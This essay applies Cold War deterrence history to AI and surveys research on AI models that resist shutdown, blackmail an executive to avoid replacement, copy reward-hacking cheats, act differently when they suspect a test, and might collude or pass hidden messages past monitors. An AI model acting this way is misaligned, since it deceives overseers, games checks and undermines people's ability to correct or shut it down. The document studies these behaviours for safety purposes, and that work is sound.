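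In the popular story, Valentin Savitsky, the captain of the submarine B-59, took the charges for an attack and wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo. Normally he would have needed only one other officer's agreement. But The National Interest's *Exposed* explains that Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and also had a say. In some accounts, Arkhipov argued with Savitsky at length until the captain calmed down and surfaced.

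Arkhipov, speaking at a Moscow conference in 1997, placed the danger after B-59 surfaced, when an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He thought the captain, Savitsky, might have dived by instinct, and that once they were under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at them or around them. A press report in the National Security Archive's collection notes that Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing. The Archive reads the talk as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. It seems reasonable to believe the danger was real without being sure that Arkhipov's veto ended it.

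In the other famous incident, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the overnight commander of a Soviet early-warning bunker when satellites indicated one American missile and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov's training had led him to expect hundreds in a real attack, and radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a false alarm. His reasoning relied on deterrence, because Americans who feared Soviet retaliation would have had no sensible reason to start a war with five missiles.

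The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Such forces raise Ellsberg's critical risk, so leaders need a more convincing alarm before they launch. People who say Petrov saved the world assume that his superiors would have launched immediately if he had passed on the warning. If Soviet leaders saw the risk as Ellsberg describes it, the design of their forces deserves some of the credit usually given to Petrov.

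The political scientist Scott Sagan offered a general explanation for such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One school of thought held that careful organisations can make dangerous technology very safe through training, discipline and backup systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Sagan searched American military records and concluded that they fitted Perrow's view better. During the missile crisis, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder that turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off before an officer stopped them.

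Backup systems can also create new dangers. American bombers used to circle near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that their crews could tell commanders whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In 1968, one bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the base. If one of the bombs had exploded, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the plane that was supposed to check on it, just as they would in a Soviet strike.

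None of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, so an optimist can count them as cases where safeguards worked. Sagan's best reply is that at Duluth and Thule the safeguards caused the trouble. Deterrence does little to prevent such accidents, because nobody chooses them. It can also make them more likely, because keeping forces ready to retaliate creates more opportunities for accidents.

### Luck or caution?

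The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. One explanation is that fear of nuclear war made their leaders cautious. Another is that they were lucky, and the same policies could easily have ended in war.

The length of the Cold War peace is only weak evidence that deterrence was reliable. The Soviet Union lasted 42 years after its first nuclear test, from 1949 until 1991. If the chance of nuclear war each year was p, the chance of avoiding it for all 42 years was (1 − p)^42, which is 66% for an annual risk of 1%, 43% for 2%, and 12% for 5%. Survival is therefore evidence against a very high annual risk, but it would not have been surprising even at 2%, which is still dangerously high. A large enough war would also have left few people to study the period, so historians were likely to be looking back on near misses.

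The evidence that caution helped prevent nuclear war comes from how leaders behaved. In 1962 President Kennedy began with a blockade rather than an air strike. Khrushchev then withdrew his missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that leaders often passed up chances to exploit their nuclear weapons, even when this meant political defeat. This restraint does not look like luck, but the case for luck is much stronger for dangers that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not negotiate away, such as a faulty alarm or a frightened submarine captain. The most plausible explanation is that fear greatly reduced the risk of deliberate war, while the risk of accidental war remained and by luck no such war occurred.

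### Which causes of restraint have good support

There is good evidence that American and Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war to be ruinous and made sacrifices to avoid one. There is also good evidence that assurances mattered as well as threats, since the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis included promises from Washington. Both countries built forces that could retaliate after a first strike, and Petrov's case suggests that this made false alarms less dangerous. People in the chain of command could also hesitate or object, which may have no equivalent inside an AI. It is uncertain how often their doubts were decisive.

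It is much less certain that the Soviet Union would have attacked without the nuclear threat. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War, and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had, would have kept the peace anyway. He may be wrong, but nobody can observe a Cold War without nuclear weapons, and the crisis datasets cannot settle the question because they leave out challenges that never happened. It is also only an assumption that ever larger arsenals produced any extra restraint.

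The record contains a good deal of evidence about L in the deterrence formula, the loss that leaders feared, but little about B, what they would have gained by attacking. If B was close to zero, the Cold War rivals were cautious and had little reason to fight, so their restraint is weak evidence that a threat can restrain an AI that stands to gain a great deal by acting.

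## What changes when the other side is one AI and not a group of people

Cold War leaders aimed their threats at governments, which consist of many people. Condition 1 for deterrence is that the threatened party decides as one actor. A single AI might seem to do this better than any government can, although it isn't obvious that "a single AI" is one actor, because one model can run as thousands of copies at once. Even an AI that met condition 1 perfectly could be harder to deter than a government, because some of the restraint in the Cold War came from the number of people involved.

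### Three ways to explain what a state does

Allison (1968), a political scientist, asked readers of *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The moves could come from one player trying to win, as most viewers would assume. They could also come from a loose alliance of organisations that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players with different aims who bargain over every move. Allison based a model of government on each possibility and drew different lessons about deterrence from each model.

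In the rational policy model, a nation weighs gains and losses much as the deterrence formula assumes, so a secure second-strike capability makes an attack less likely.

In the organisational process model, leaders can choose only from the few actions their organisations have already rehearsed. The risk of nuclear war then depends less on the balance of weapons than on who can launch a missile and what happens when forces go on alert. In 1914 the Russian tsar could mobilise his whole army or none of it, because the army had not rehearsed a partial mobilisation.

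In the bureaucratic politics model, officials bargain with each other, and the result may be something none of them wanted. Whether a war starts depends on which officials can start one and whether any of them could solve a problem of their own by doing so. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who designed the attack, had warned that in a long war he had "no confidence in our ultimate victory".

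Allison tested the models on the American response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. At first, most of President Kennedy's advisers liked the idea of a small, precise air strike. The air force replied that it could not guarantee to destroy the missiles, partly because it had classified them as "mobile", and it planned a much larger attack. A week later, civilian experts found that moving the missiles took six days. The air force's mistake had helped push Kennedy towards the more cautious option, a naval blockade. Kennedy then told the navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison worked out from where the navy boarded a freighter that its ships had probably stayed where they were.

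Allison admitted that this reconstruction was partly speculative. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein argued that the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of it still failed to explain the crisis. But it seems safe to say at least that a threat against a government has to work on a collection of offices and people, some of whom may not do what their leader decides.

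The organisational model may fit an AI better than one would expect. Its basic forecast is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it did today. If training has given an AI strong habits, the same forecast could hold for it, and a new threat might have little effect on its behaviour even though the AI is a single actor.

### When a group counts as an agent

List, a philosopher, argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a group such as a government can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly. He defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. Firms and states qualify because we can't make good sense of what they do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do villagers who merely cooperate on a shared project.

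List also notes that a group can hold a view that none of its members hold. Suppose three officials agree that attacking makes sense only if the first strike will succeed, the enemy's allies will stay out and the public will support the war. Each official doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose attacking. But if they vote on each question separately, every assumption passes by two votes to one, and a council that follows those votes will attack even though every member was deterred. The same could happen to an AI system that combined the judgements of several models.

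List suggests that we can think of group agents as artificial intelligences that run on people instead of electronics. If so, states have been deterring artificial intelligences for centuries. But List also points out a difference that matters a great deal for deterrence. People are the parts of a group but only among the causes of an AI. A group cannot act unless some of its members act, while an AI, once running, can keep acting with little or no human input.

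### What the people inside a government contribute

When the other side is a group of people, its leaders have something personal to lose. A nuclear war would have threatened the lives of the people who ordered it. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a similar effect in companies. An executive may pass up a profitable opportunity for the company out of fear of personal legal trouble. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the risk. So the person who has to act often has a smaller B and a larger L than the group does.

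An AI has no directors with their own lives to worry about. Courts can punish the people who build, own or operate it, which may make those people more careful. But this gives the AI a reason to hold back only if it cares what happens to them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee. Walmart would screen its staff more carefully, but an employee set on murder for private reasons would have little to fear.

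People can also refuse orders or hold back a warning, as Petrov did. Suppose an attack needs ten officers to carry out their orders, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If ten copies of one AI fill the same posts and always decide alike, the chance is still 20%. The 89% figure is too high for real officers, because the same training teaches all of them to obey, so their decisions are not fully independent. An AI might still need people's help for part of its plan, and they could refuse.

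But disobedience can also work against peace. Kennedy was trying to be careful when the navy resisted him. If a threat did persuade an AI that acted as a single agent, no subordinate could ignore the AI's decision.

People also leak secrets. Shortly before the missile crisis, Castro's private pilot boasted after a night of drinking in Havana that Cuba had atomic weapons. A refugee's report of this reached the CIA along with a thousand others, many of them false. Leaks like this are unreliable, but they raise the chance that the other side will respond in time, so anyone planning a surprise has to allow for them.

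Government officials can let secrets slip when they socialize, and an AI has no such social life. But its developer can read its messages and often its written reasoning, which is far more than the CIA could see of Khrushchev's thinking. These records can still be incomplete or misleading. Written reasoning can leave out what actually drove a decision, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, suggests that very capable AIs could pass each other hidden messages through slightly odd wording or code. Whether an AI leaks more or less than a government therefore depends on how well people can monitor it.

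Governments are also slow. Kennedy and his advisers argued for most of a week before he announced the blockade. He speculated that they would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs of the missiles had reached him a week later. Delay gives doubters a chance to speak and allows time for threats and offers to arrive.

An AI that thinks quickly might get through a week's worth of arguments in minutes, so it need not be rash, but the people facing it would be short of time. Kennedy could watch the Soviet ships stop and then decide what to do next. Against a much faster opponent, people might have to decide on their penalties and offers beforehand, with little chance to correct a misunderstanding.

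Finally, the members of a government share many values with the people they might attack. By Allison's account, Kennedy's advisers rejected the air strike for two reasons, one of them moral. They thought the United States could not carry out a surprise attack like the one it had suffered at Pearl Harbor. Such scruples make an attack less attractive. As Arbital notes, even a ruthless tobacco company employs people who would object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. Shared values also help the side making a threat guess what the other side would hate to lose.

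It is uncertain whether an AI has such values. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers try to train good values into them. But Arbel and colleagues compare this training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn not to urinate indoors, or it may conclude that the bedroom is allowed.

### Do copies of one model act as one?

An instance is one running copy of a model, usually with its own task and its own memory of the conversation. A developer can start thousands of instances from the same weights, the numbers set by training. Human politics has no exact equivalent. Identical twins share genes but have different memories and habits.

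Instances of one model may not share a single will. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some evidence of this from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests of its code was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade any trick to get around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

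Most of the experiments used a single model, so the agents in them all had the same weights. These agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat pass the automatic check went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, again with one model. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.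 When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

So instances of one model can behave quite differently, depending on what each has seen. But they were not independent. When Vaid showed three accepted cheats to agents running the model used in most of the experiments, all of them cheated, as did 94% and 68% of agents running two other models. A model seems more like a large group of people with the same temperament, who act alike unless they hear different news, than like one person in many places. In the example of the ten officers, this puts the chance that at least one copy refuses between 20% and 89%, and closer to 20% if all ten receive the same briefing.

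These experiments are much better evidence about habits than about plans. No agent had to keep a secret or work towards a distant goal, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Some agents may have copied a cheat only because they learned from it how to pass a test that no correct code could pass. The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

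*A Common-Sense Case* argues that AIs with conflicting goals could still band together against people, because they could negotiate with each other far faster than with us. It compares them to colonisers from rival nations, who hated each other but still divided up a territory at the inhabitants' expense. The AIs might even agree to build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. A reader replied that AIs partly aligned with human interests would be more likely to side with people, as the Allies sided with each other in the Second World War.

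Vaid's results suggest that fast communication can spread restraint as well as misconduct. In one experiment, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated. Warnings also work only if some agent chooses to send them. In a 2026 incident described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents appear to have spread bad behaviour through a message board, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so they were probably not a representative sample.

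### What does switching off one instance punish?

A dictator who is killed loses life and rule, but it is much less clear what an AI loses when someone switches off one instance, because that depends on what the AI values.

If an AI instance cares only about finishing its present task, being switched off matters to it only before the task is done, so punishment may come too late to deter it. If it cares about a goal that a thousand other instances share, losing one of them is a small setback, and the developer's customers may start a replacement within seconds. If it cares about the survival of its model, only a penalty that affects the model can deter it.

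Replacement by a successor raises the same problem. A successor with the same goals might be no loss to the AI it replaces, and might even be a gain if it is more capable. A successor with different goals could be a serious loss, but developers replace their models regularly, so an AI that minded this would expect it whether or not it behaved. In the formula, r would be close to q. By contrast, a Soviet leader who lost office left behind the same country, with the same cities to protect.

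Arbel and colleagues describe how hard it could be even to find the offender. In their example, a user asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and calls on several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the swarm has been using a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist. They argue that penalizing a different AI will not deter the one that did wrong.

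One response is to punish every instance of the model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances, each with an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a serious rule, and the company catches every offence and retires the whole model after the first one. An instance that behaves well still faces a 63% chance of retirement because of what the others do. Breaking the rule raises that chance to 100%, so q − r is only 0.37, compared with 1 if the company punished only the offender. If retirement is a loss of 100, the threat can outweigh a gain from breaking the rule of up to 37, instead of up to 100.

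If the instances always decided alike, however, none would break the rule unless they all did. An instance that understood this could expect the others to comply if it did, and r would fall to zero. Collective punishment therefore works best when the copies decide alike, and Vaid's agents did so only when they had seen the same things.

Another response is to punish one instance as an example to the rest. One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing this. Agents who saw an accepted cheat copied it 96% of the time. When the record had an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's writer had been penalised, 68% still copied it. Because the line mentioned both, the result cannot show how much the penalty contributed to the drop.

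Switching off an instance can also be useful without deterring anything. In another experiment, agents saw an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem without access to teammates' work. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect did not carry over. Ending the old conversation would have removed that part of the effect by what Schelling would call brute force.

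Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that a court could punish. People would own it, AIs would run it, and it would hold money and computing power in its own name. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. They expect badly run companies to fail over time, and each survivor to behave like one actor with something to lose. This is a sensible way to try to bring about conditions 1 and 2 instead of hoping that they hold. But it depends on AIs being unable to get what they need in other ways. An AI that could steal computing power would have much less to fear from a fine.

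### Is a company a better comparison, and does it matter?

Experience with corporations is only a partial guide to living with a superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far beyond any person's. People sometimes call corporations superintelligences and conclude that we already know how to live with such things. Arbital accepts part of the comparison, since Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft that set out to play the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player, because people cannot combine their thinking on a single hard problem. A company also thinks no faster than its staff, and it operates among governments and rival companies of similar ability.

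Arbital contrasts this with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could:

- improve its own basic methods of thinking
- think and act faster than people or companies could react
- put all its computing power into one larger mind
- run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly
- turn a short lead over rival AI projects into a very large one
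- invent tactics or technologies that let it ignore everyone else's wishes

It would also want to remove all opposition, including every human being.

These differences are good reasons not to infer that AI is safe because companies are. They are weaker evidence that nobody could deter an AI, because most of them concern the AI's power, which bears on condition 6. A government with the same advantages would be just as hard to punish. The example assumes that the AI wants to remove everyone, which doesn't follow from its being one AI. Perfect cooperation between copies bears most directly on condition 1, but the copies in Vaid's networks did not come close to it. Future systems might, particularly if developers train them to work in teams.

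The philosopher Goldstein, who also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, takes nearly the opposite view in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* The paper takes a theory of why states fail to reach bargains and applies it to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. Goldstein means the analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union or government of different ones. On this view, the agents' internal makeup will matter less than the structure of the game they are playing.

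This is partly right, because the deterrence formula gives the same result for a cabinet and a computer program that weigh the same B, L, q and r. Allison's rational policy model leaves out how a government works internally for the same reason, and it is often good enough.

But an agent's internal makeup helps determine those four numbers. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of losing 100 was enough to deter an actor that would gain 10. Suppose that actor was a ruler. If a swarm of AI instances had the same opportunity and faced the same chance of punishment, but would lose only one replaceable instance, L might be 1. Its expected loss would then be 0.3 instead of 30, which is less than the gain of 10, so the swarm would go ahead.

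Opponents at war sometimes limit the damage by sparing each other's cities and civilians. Goldstein argues in his paper that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare, which would make such limits harder to agree on. One remedy he suggests is to give AI systems some physical territory, which would make little sense if the kind of opponent hardly mattered.

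## Whether threatened penalties change what an AI does

An AI may lose very little when one replaceable instance of it is switched off. But the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any AI with a goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether an AI wants to cure diseases or win at chess, it will usually achieve less once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death.

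If this is right, people could threaten an AI with shutdown without knowing much else about what it values, which would help a great deal with condition 2. But how much the AI would lose from shutdown would still depend on its goal and on what replaced it. An AI that cares only about curing diseases, and expects to cure ten, would lose only one cure if its replacement would cure nine.

### Do current models have anything to lose?

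Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind an AI with a lasting goal that can foresee a shutdown and work out how it would affect that goal. Current language models fit this description only in part. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that several leading models sometimes sabotage a shutdown mechanism so that they can finish a task. But an instance usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. It can't take into account a penalty imposed on another instance last week unless someone trains the model on it or mentions it in the prompt. People therefore have to meet condition 3 again in almost every conversation.

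A model's preferences can also shift with small changes in wording. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models a questionnaire that measures impatience in people, with choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. When a new conversation mentioned pressure, the models discounted later rewards 2.8 times as steeply as usual. When the same sentence came after a model had already answered once, they discounted them 12.6 times as steeply. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the answers partly reflect what the questioner seems to want, which makes them a poor guide to what the model would try to avoid losing.

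Another approach is to invent a loss and see whether the model avoids it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. With no penalty, every model picked 3 every time. The researchers then told the models that picking 3 would also bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly kept picking 3 while the pain was mild and stopped once the rating passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every rating.

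The three models that switched behaved much as the deterrence formula predicts, with B fixed at one point and L rising. But no pain followed, and nobody knows whether these models can feel any. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) warns that the models may have relied on the everyday meaning of the word "pain", or just compared two numbers. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) adds two more possible explanations, learned social scripts and habits of following instructions.

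Deterrence may not depend on whether the AI suffers. A threat works on anything that reliably acts as if it had something to lose, which is how Achen and Snidal defended deterrence theory for governments. But these experiments can't show whether an AI would still avoid the penalty if breaking the rule brought a large gain instead of a single point in a game, which does matter for deterrence.

### Audits and blackmail

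The best-known scenario in which an AI has a lot to gain by misbehaving comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. An agent with a harmless business goal at a fictional company learns from the company's email that it faces replacement. In one version, it also learns that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. According to the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, models from every developer in the study resorted to blackmail or similar behaviour in at least some cases.

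*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether the prospect of an audit prevents harmful behaviour. Each prompt to Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek's R1 stated a 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95% chance of an audit. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. The models' written reasoning also engaged more with the chance of an audit, which suggests that they had processed the notice.

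Warnings about consequences for others made no consistent difference. The models generally acknowledged that engineers would lose their jobs, or that other agent instances would go offline, and carried on at about the same rate. The paper's explanation is that self-preservation outweighed these harms, which may be right, but the models would have behaved the same way if they gave the harms no weight. Either way, the result is a bad sign for collective punishment, which relies on an instance caring what happens to the others.

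The deterrence formula makes it hard to explain why the audits worked. The agent faces shutdown even if it behaves, so if shutdown is the only loss it cares about, r is close to 1 and an audit can't raise q much above r. The threat then fails for lack of assurance, the fifth condition. The audits may have worked by denial instead, because blackmail is less likely to save the agent if it is discovered. Or the agent may have taken the mention of an audit as a sign that it should behave, or that someone was testing it.

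In one of the paper's conditions, the prompt replaced the audit with a statement that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, R1's improved somewhat, and Sonnet 4's improved as much as it did when an audit was very likely. Sonnet 4 may therefore have responded to audits because they suggested a test, without weighing a penalty. That explanation fits Opus 4's response to audits less well.

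*From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the scenario to 22 models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 91% of runs under the ordinary prompt and in 71% when the prompt mentioned that a compliance team would review its actions. A plain instruction not to endanger human safety cut the rate to 9%. Monitoring made little difference to DeepSeek V3.2, which blackmailed the executive in 94% of runs when it expected a review and 98% when it expected none.

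The newest Claude and GPT models in the post misbehaved in at most 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. These models seem to have had no benefit from misbehaving (B) for a penalty to outweigh. They may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as one, and a commenter suggested that more realistic prompts might raise the rates. If the good behaviour is real, training reduced misbehaviour here much more than any audit did.

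Shutdown is also an awkward penalty because it deters only an AI that wants to keep running, and such an AI might resort to harmful acts to avoid being shut down, as in the blackmail scenario. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed the executive in 24% of runs when it faced replacement but had no conflict with the company over goals. The smaller models in an earlier study almost never did so unless they faced both replacement and a goal conflict. A developer who strengthened an AI's wish to survive, so as to have something to threaten, would increase L for acts that lead to shutdown. But this would also increase B for any act that prevents shutdown, including disabling the people or systems that carry out the threat.

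### When a fine becomes a price

The costs and benefits of breaking a rule are easier to compare when both are in money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play Penny, an office assistant who helps staff choose suppliers and monitors costs. Penny had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. A note from the legal department mentioned a new state regulation, which in its strictest wording required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so compliance cost $2,400 more.

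A fine offsets that difference when its size multiplied by the chance of paying it reaches $2,400. Penny saw only a verbal description of the risk, and Okamoto and colleagues assigned that description a rough probability for their own analysis.

| Fine | Stated risk of an audit | Break-even probability | Assumed probability | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 1 | 0.2 | $480 |
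| $4,800 | "possible" | 1/2 | 0.5 | $2,400 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 1/3 | 0.8 | $5,760 |

The smallest fine was too low to make compliance the cheaper choice even if an audit were certain, and the largest should have been more than enough. The true break-even points are a little higher, because the certified suppliers also had worse reviews and took about five days longer to deliver.

The smallest fine made two models comply less often, although on the simple formula a small fine might be useless but should never reduce compliance. Under the strict wording with no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% of the time. Its compliance fell to 34% with the smallest fine and returned to 100% with the largest. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48% with the smallest fine. Five other models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, stayed at 100%. With only 25 runs per condition, drops of a few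 points in other models could be chance, but the drops in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B are far too large for that.

Grok's compliance depended on how firmly the rule was worded. It complied almost as fully when the note used "expects" as when it used "requires". But when the note only mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation, Grok complied 60% of the time with no fine and 8% of the time with the smallest fine.

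Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of Israeli daycare centres, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When the centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they went on doing so after the centres dropped the fine. A common explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, but the fine made them feel they were buying extra time.

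A second explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would expel the child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. The same could be true of Penny. A legal requirement with no stated penalty might carry a serious one, and the note about a $2,400 fine and unlikely audits removed that worry. On this reading, Gemini 3 Flash sensibly lowered its estimate of qL, and the formula still holds.

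To test whether models treat a penalty as a price, Okamoto and colleagues replaced the word "fine" with other words. With the middle amount and the softer wording, Gemini complied 64% of the time with a "fine" and 28% with a "charge", which fits the price explanation if "charge" sounds more like a price. But it complied 60% of the time with a "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial. The evidence is weak because each word was tested in only 25 runs.

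Unlike the parents, Penny started each conversation afresh. If someone deletes the line about the fine, the next instance will have no memory of a price, so the damage should be easier to undo than it was at the daycare centres.

A more important difference is that the parents paid their own fines, while Penny's employer would have paid Penny's. The notice didn't threaten the AI itself. The experiment is good evidence that some models weigh a stated penalty against a stated saving on someone else's behalf, which is useful to know about an agent that does a company's purchasing. It partly meets condition 2, since Penny had instructions to protect the company's money. An AI pursuing its own aims might not care about that money.

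### Threats to make a model try harder

Some users believe that threats improve a model's work. Threatening a model to get a correct answer is compellence, since it demands an action instead of forbidding one. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested whether threats and tips improve answers, using five models, 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions. They threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and they offered tips of up to a trillion dollars. One prompt included an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly 100 times out of 100.

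None of this had a meaningful overall effect. Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, but nobody could predict which questions would see a gain. The shutdown email made the two Gemini models worse at the engineering questions because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering.

These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. A threat can change a model's choices but not what it knows, so it can't improve the answers of a model that is already doing its best. A threat to punch a language model also can't be carried out. The experiment is a good reason not to threaten a chatbot in the hope of better answers, but it leaves open whether a believable penalty could stop an agent from cheating.

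Ozer and Nti came closer to answering that question with coding tasks similar to those in Vaid's experiments, where one faulty test contradicted the written instructions. Here the threat of shutdown pressed the agent to finish the task, so an agent that feared shutdown should have cheated more. The three models that cheated in the main experiment did so in 68% of runs without pressure and 67% under the threat. Reminders of repeated failure and criticism raised the figure to 86%. Ozer and Nti suggest that the models may have cheated more under criticism because it looks like part of ordinary work, while an open threat of replacement looks like part of a test.

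A threat can have more effect when the model is playing a character. When Ozer and Nti asked one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to imagine having human impulses, it chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 25% of written dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models played members of the public who might steal or start a fight, and the simulated crime rate fell as the expected punishment became harsher. Models have evidently learned how punishment affects people, but whether an agent applies that knowledge to itself probably depends on how strongly the situation prompts it to act like a person.

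### Penalties after the act

Carrying out a penalty may not change an agent's later behaviour either. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where nearly all the sanctions fell on one agent, whose prompt had set it up to cause trouble. The sanctions did not change its behaviour. All three researchers had helped to design the system they tested, which blocks forbidden acts in advance.

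A penalty during training is different, because it changes the model itself. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against an automatic grader that the models could fool, for instance by confidently inventing details. Random audits replaced some of the grader's scores with a more reliable measure of quality and penalized answers that the grader had overrated. The researchers varied how often audits happened but kept the expected penalty the same, so rarer audits carried larger penalties.

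The formula treats a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 20% chance of losing 10 as equal, but they had different effects in training. With each tenfold increase in audit frequency, independent judges preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with severe penalties were barely better than none. Research on human crime also finds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

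However, each audit also replaced a misleading score with a better one, so a model audited ten times as often received far more accurate feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of the fine.

The models in this experiment were more like the scolded dog than the Soviet planner. They never read a notice about fines and may not have expected to be fined. Training simply made the punished behaviour less common. That can be very useful, but it is not evidence that the same models would respond to a new penalty they had only read about.

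### A feared loss or a hint?

Most of these results have two possible explanations. The agent may treat a stated penalty as a loss to avoid or as a hint about what the people in charge want. The difference matters little for everyday purposes, but it matters when an AI's aims conflict with ours. The prospect of a loss could restrain that AI, while a hint works only on an AI that is inclined to do what people want, and such an AI hardly needs deterring.

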